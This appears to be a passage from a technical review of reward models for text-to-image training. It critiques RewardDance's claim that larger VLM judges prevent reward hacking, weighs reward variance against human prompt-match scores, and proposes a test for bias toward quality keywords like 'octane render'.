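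Giving a judge more reports can also make its choices worse. In a photo-editing example, GPT-4o switched to the correct choice when given a face-recognition score, then back to the wrong one when given the other reports as well.

Do and colleagues didn't train a generator on AutoRater's scores, so nobody knows whether those scores stay reliable under optimisation. AutoRater's specialists are themselves learned models that a generator could exploit. Better agreement with human ratings doesn't rule out a bias towards polish, because the raters may share it.

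### Larger judges

Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *RewardDance*, claim that making the judge larger solves reward hacking. They work at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, and fine-tuned VLMs with between 1 billion and 26 billion parameters. Each judge receives two pictures x₁ and x₂, the prompt y and an instruction i about what to compare, and the reward is

r = P("yes" | x₁, x₂, y, i)

where "yes" means that the new picture is better than a reference picture. The references are the best of several pictures from the generator before this training. Wu and colleagues then trained FLUX.1-dev and ByteDance's own generator, Seedream 3.0, with Xu and colleagues' ReFL method.

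Wu and colleagues measure hacking by the variance of the reward late in training. Scores from the 1B and 2B judges soon settled into a narrow range, which the team takes as a sign that the generator keeps repeating one kind of high-scoring picture. Scores from the 26B judge stayed spread out.

Reward variance is a poor measure of hacking, though. The reward is a probability, so if its average is m, its variance can't exceed m × (1 − m), which is 0.25 at an average of 0.5 but only about 0.01 at 0.99. A small judge that scores nearly every picture close to 1 will therefore show low variance however varied the pictures are. A larger judge may also give more widely spread scores to the same pictures. Having both judges score the same pictures, or measuring the variety of the pictures directly, could show whether a difference in variance comes from the judges or the pictures.

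The human evaluation is more convincing. Evaluators checked whether pictures for 240 prompts showed the key elements, on a scale up to 100.

| Judge used in training | Judge's accuracy on unfamiliar data | FLUX.1-dev | Seedream 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 67.0 | 74.1 |
| 1B | 69.1% | 70.7 | 74.9 |
| 2B | 69.6% | 72.4 | 75.3 |
| 4B | 71.9% | 72.2 | 79.5 |
| 8B | 71.9% | 73.0 | 81.6 |
| 26B | 80.9% | 73.6 | 84.8 |

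Larger judges generally led to better prompt match, especially for Seedream. For FLUX.1-dev, the smallest judge produced more than half of the total gain. Even the 1B judge, despite its low variance, slightly improved prompt match for both generators.

Besides using a larger judge, two other changes also helped. With an 8B judge, better reference pictures raised Seedream's score from 80.6 to 83.6, and training the judge on written explanations raised it from 81.6 to 83.6.

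But these ratings only cover prompt match, and Wu and colleagues leave aesthetics for future work. Their example instruction covers objects, written text, style and setting. A generator could score well on all four while its colours become less and less natural, so the results don't show that a larger judge is less biased towards glossy images. HPSv3 is also built on a VLM, yet it did worst of the nine judges on requests for unattractive images, so a more capable base model doesn't guarantee a less biased judge.

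### Human raters and quality keywords

People rated pictures from the generators trained with SRPO, Adv-GRPO and RewardDance, while the evidence for PRDP and VARD comes from other judges and automatic measures. None of these trials measured how quality keywords affected the score before and after the remedy.

Deng and colleagues show sample pictures for one prompt that includes the keywords "octane render, HD, high-detail" and another that mentions ArtStation and Unreal Engine. They didn't make versions of these prompts without the keywords, so the pictures can't isolate the keywords' effect. SRPO's "CG Render" is close in meaning to "octane render", but it is a style word in the judge's text.

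A suitable test would be fairly inexpensive. It would use one generator trained with the remedy and one trained without it, each producing images of the same subjects from prompts with and without "8k, octane render". The judge would score every image against the plain prompt, and people would compare the images in each pair. If the remedy works against this bias, the judge should score the keyword images higher only where people also prefer them.
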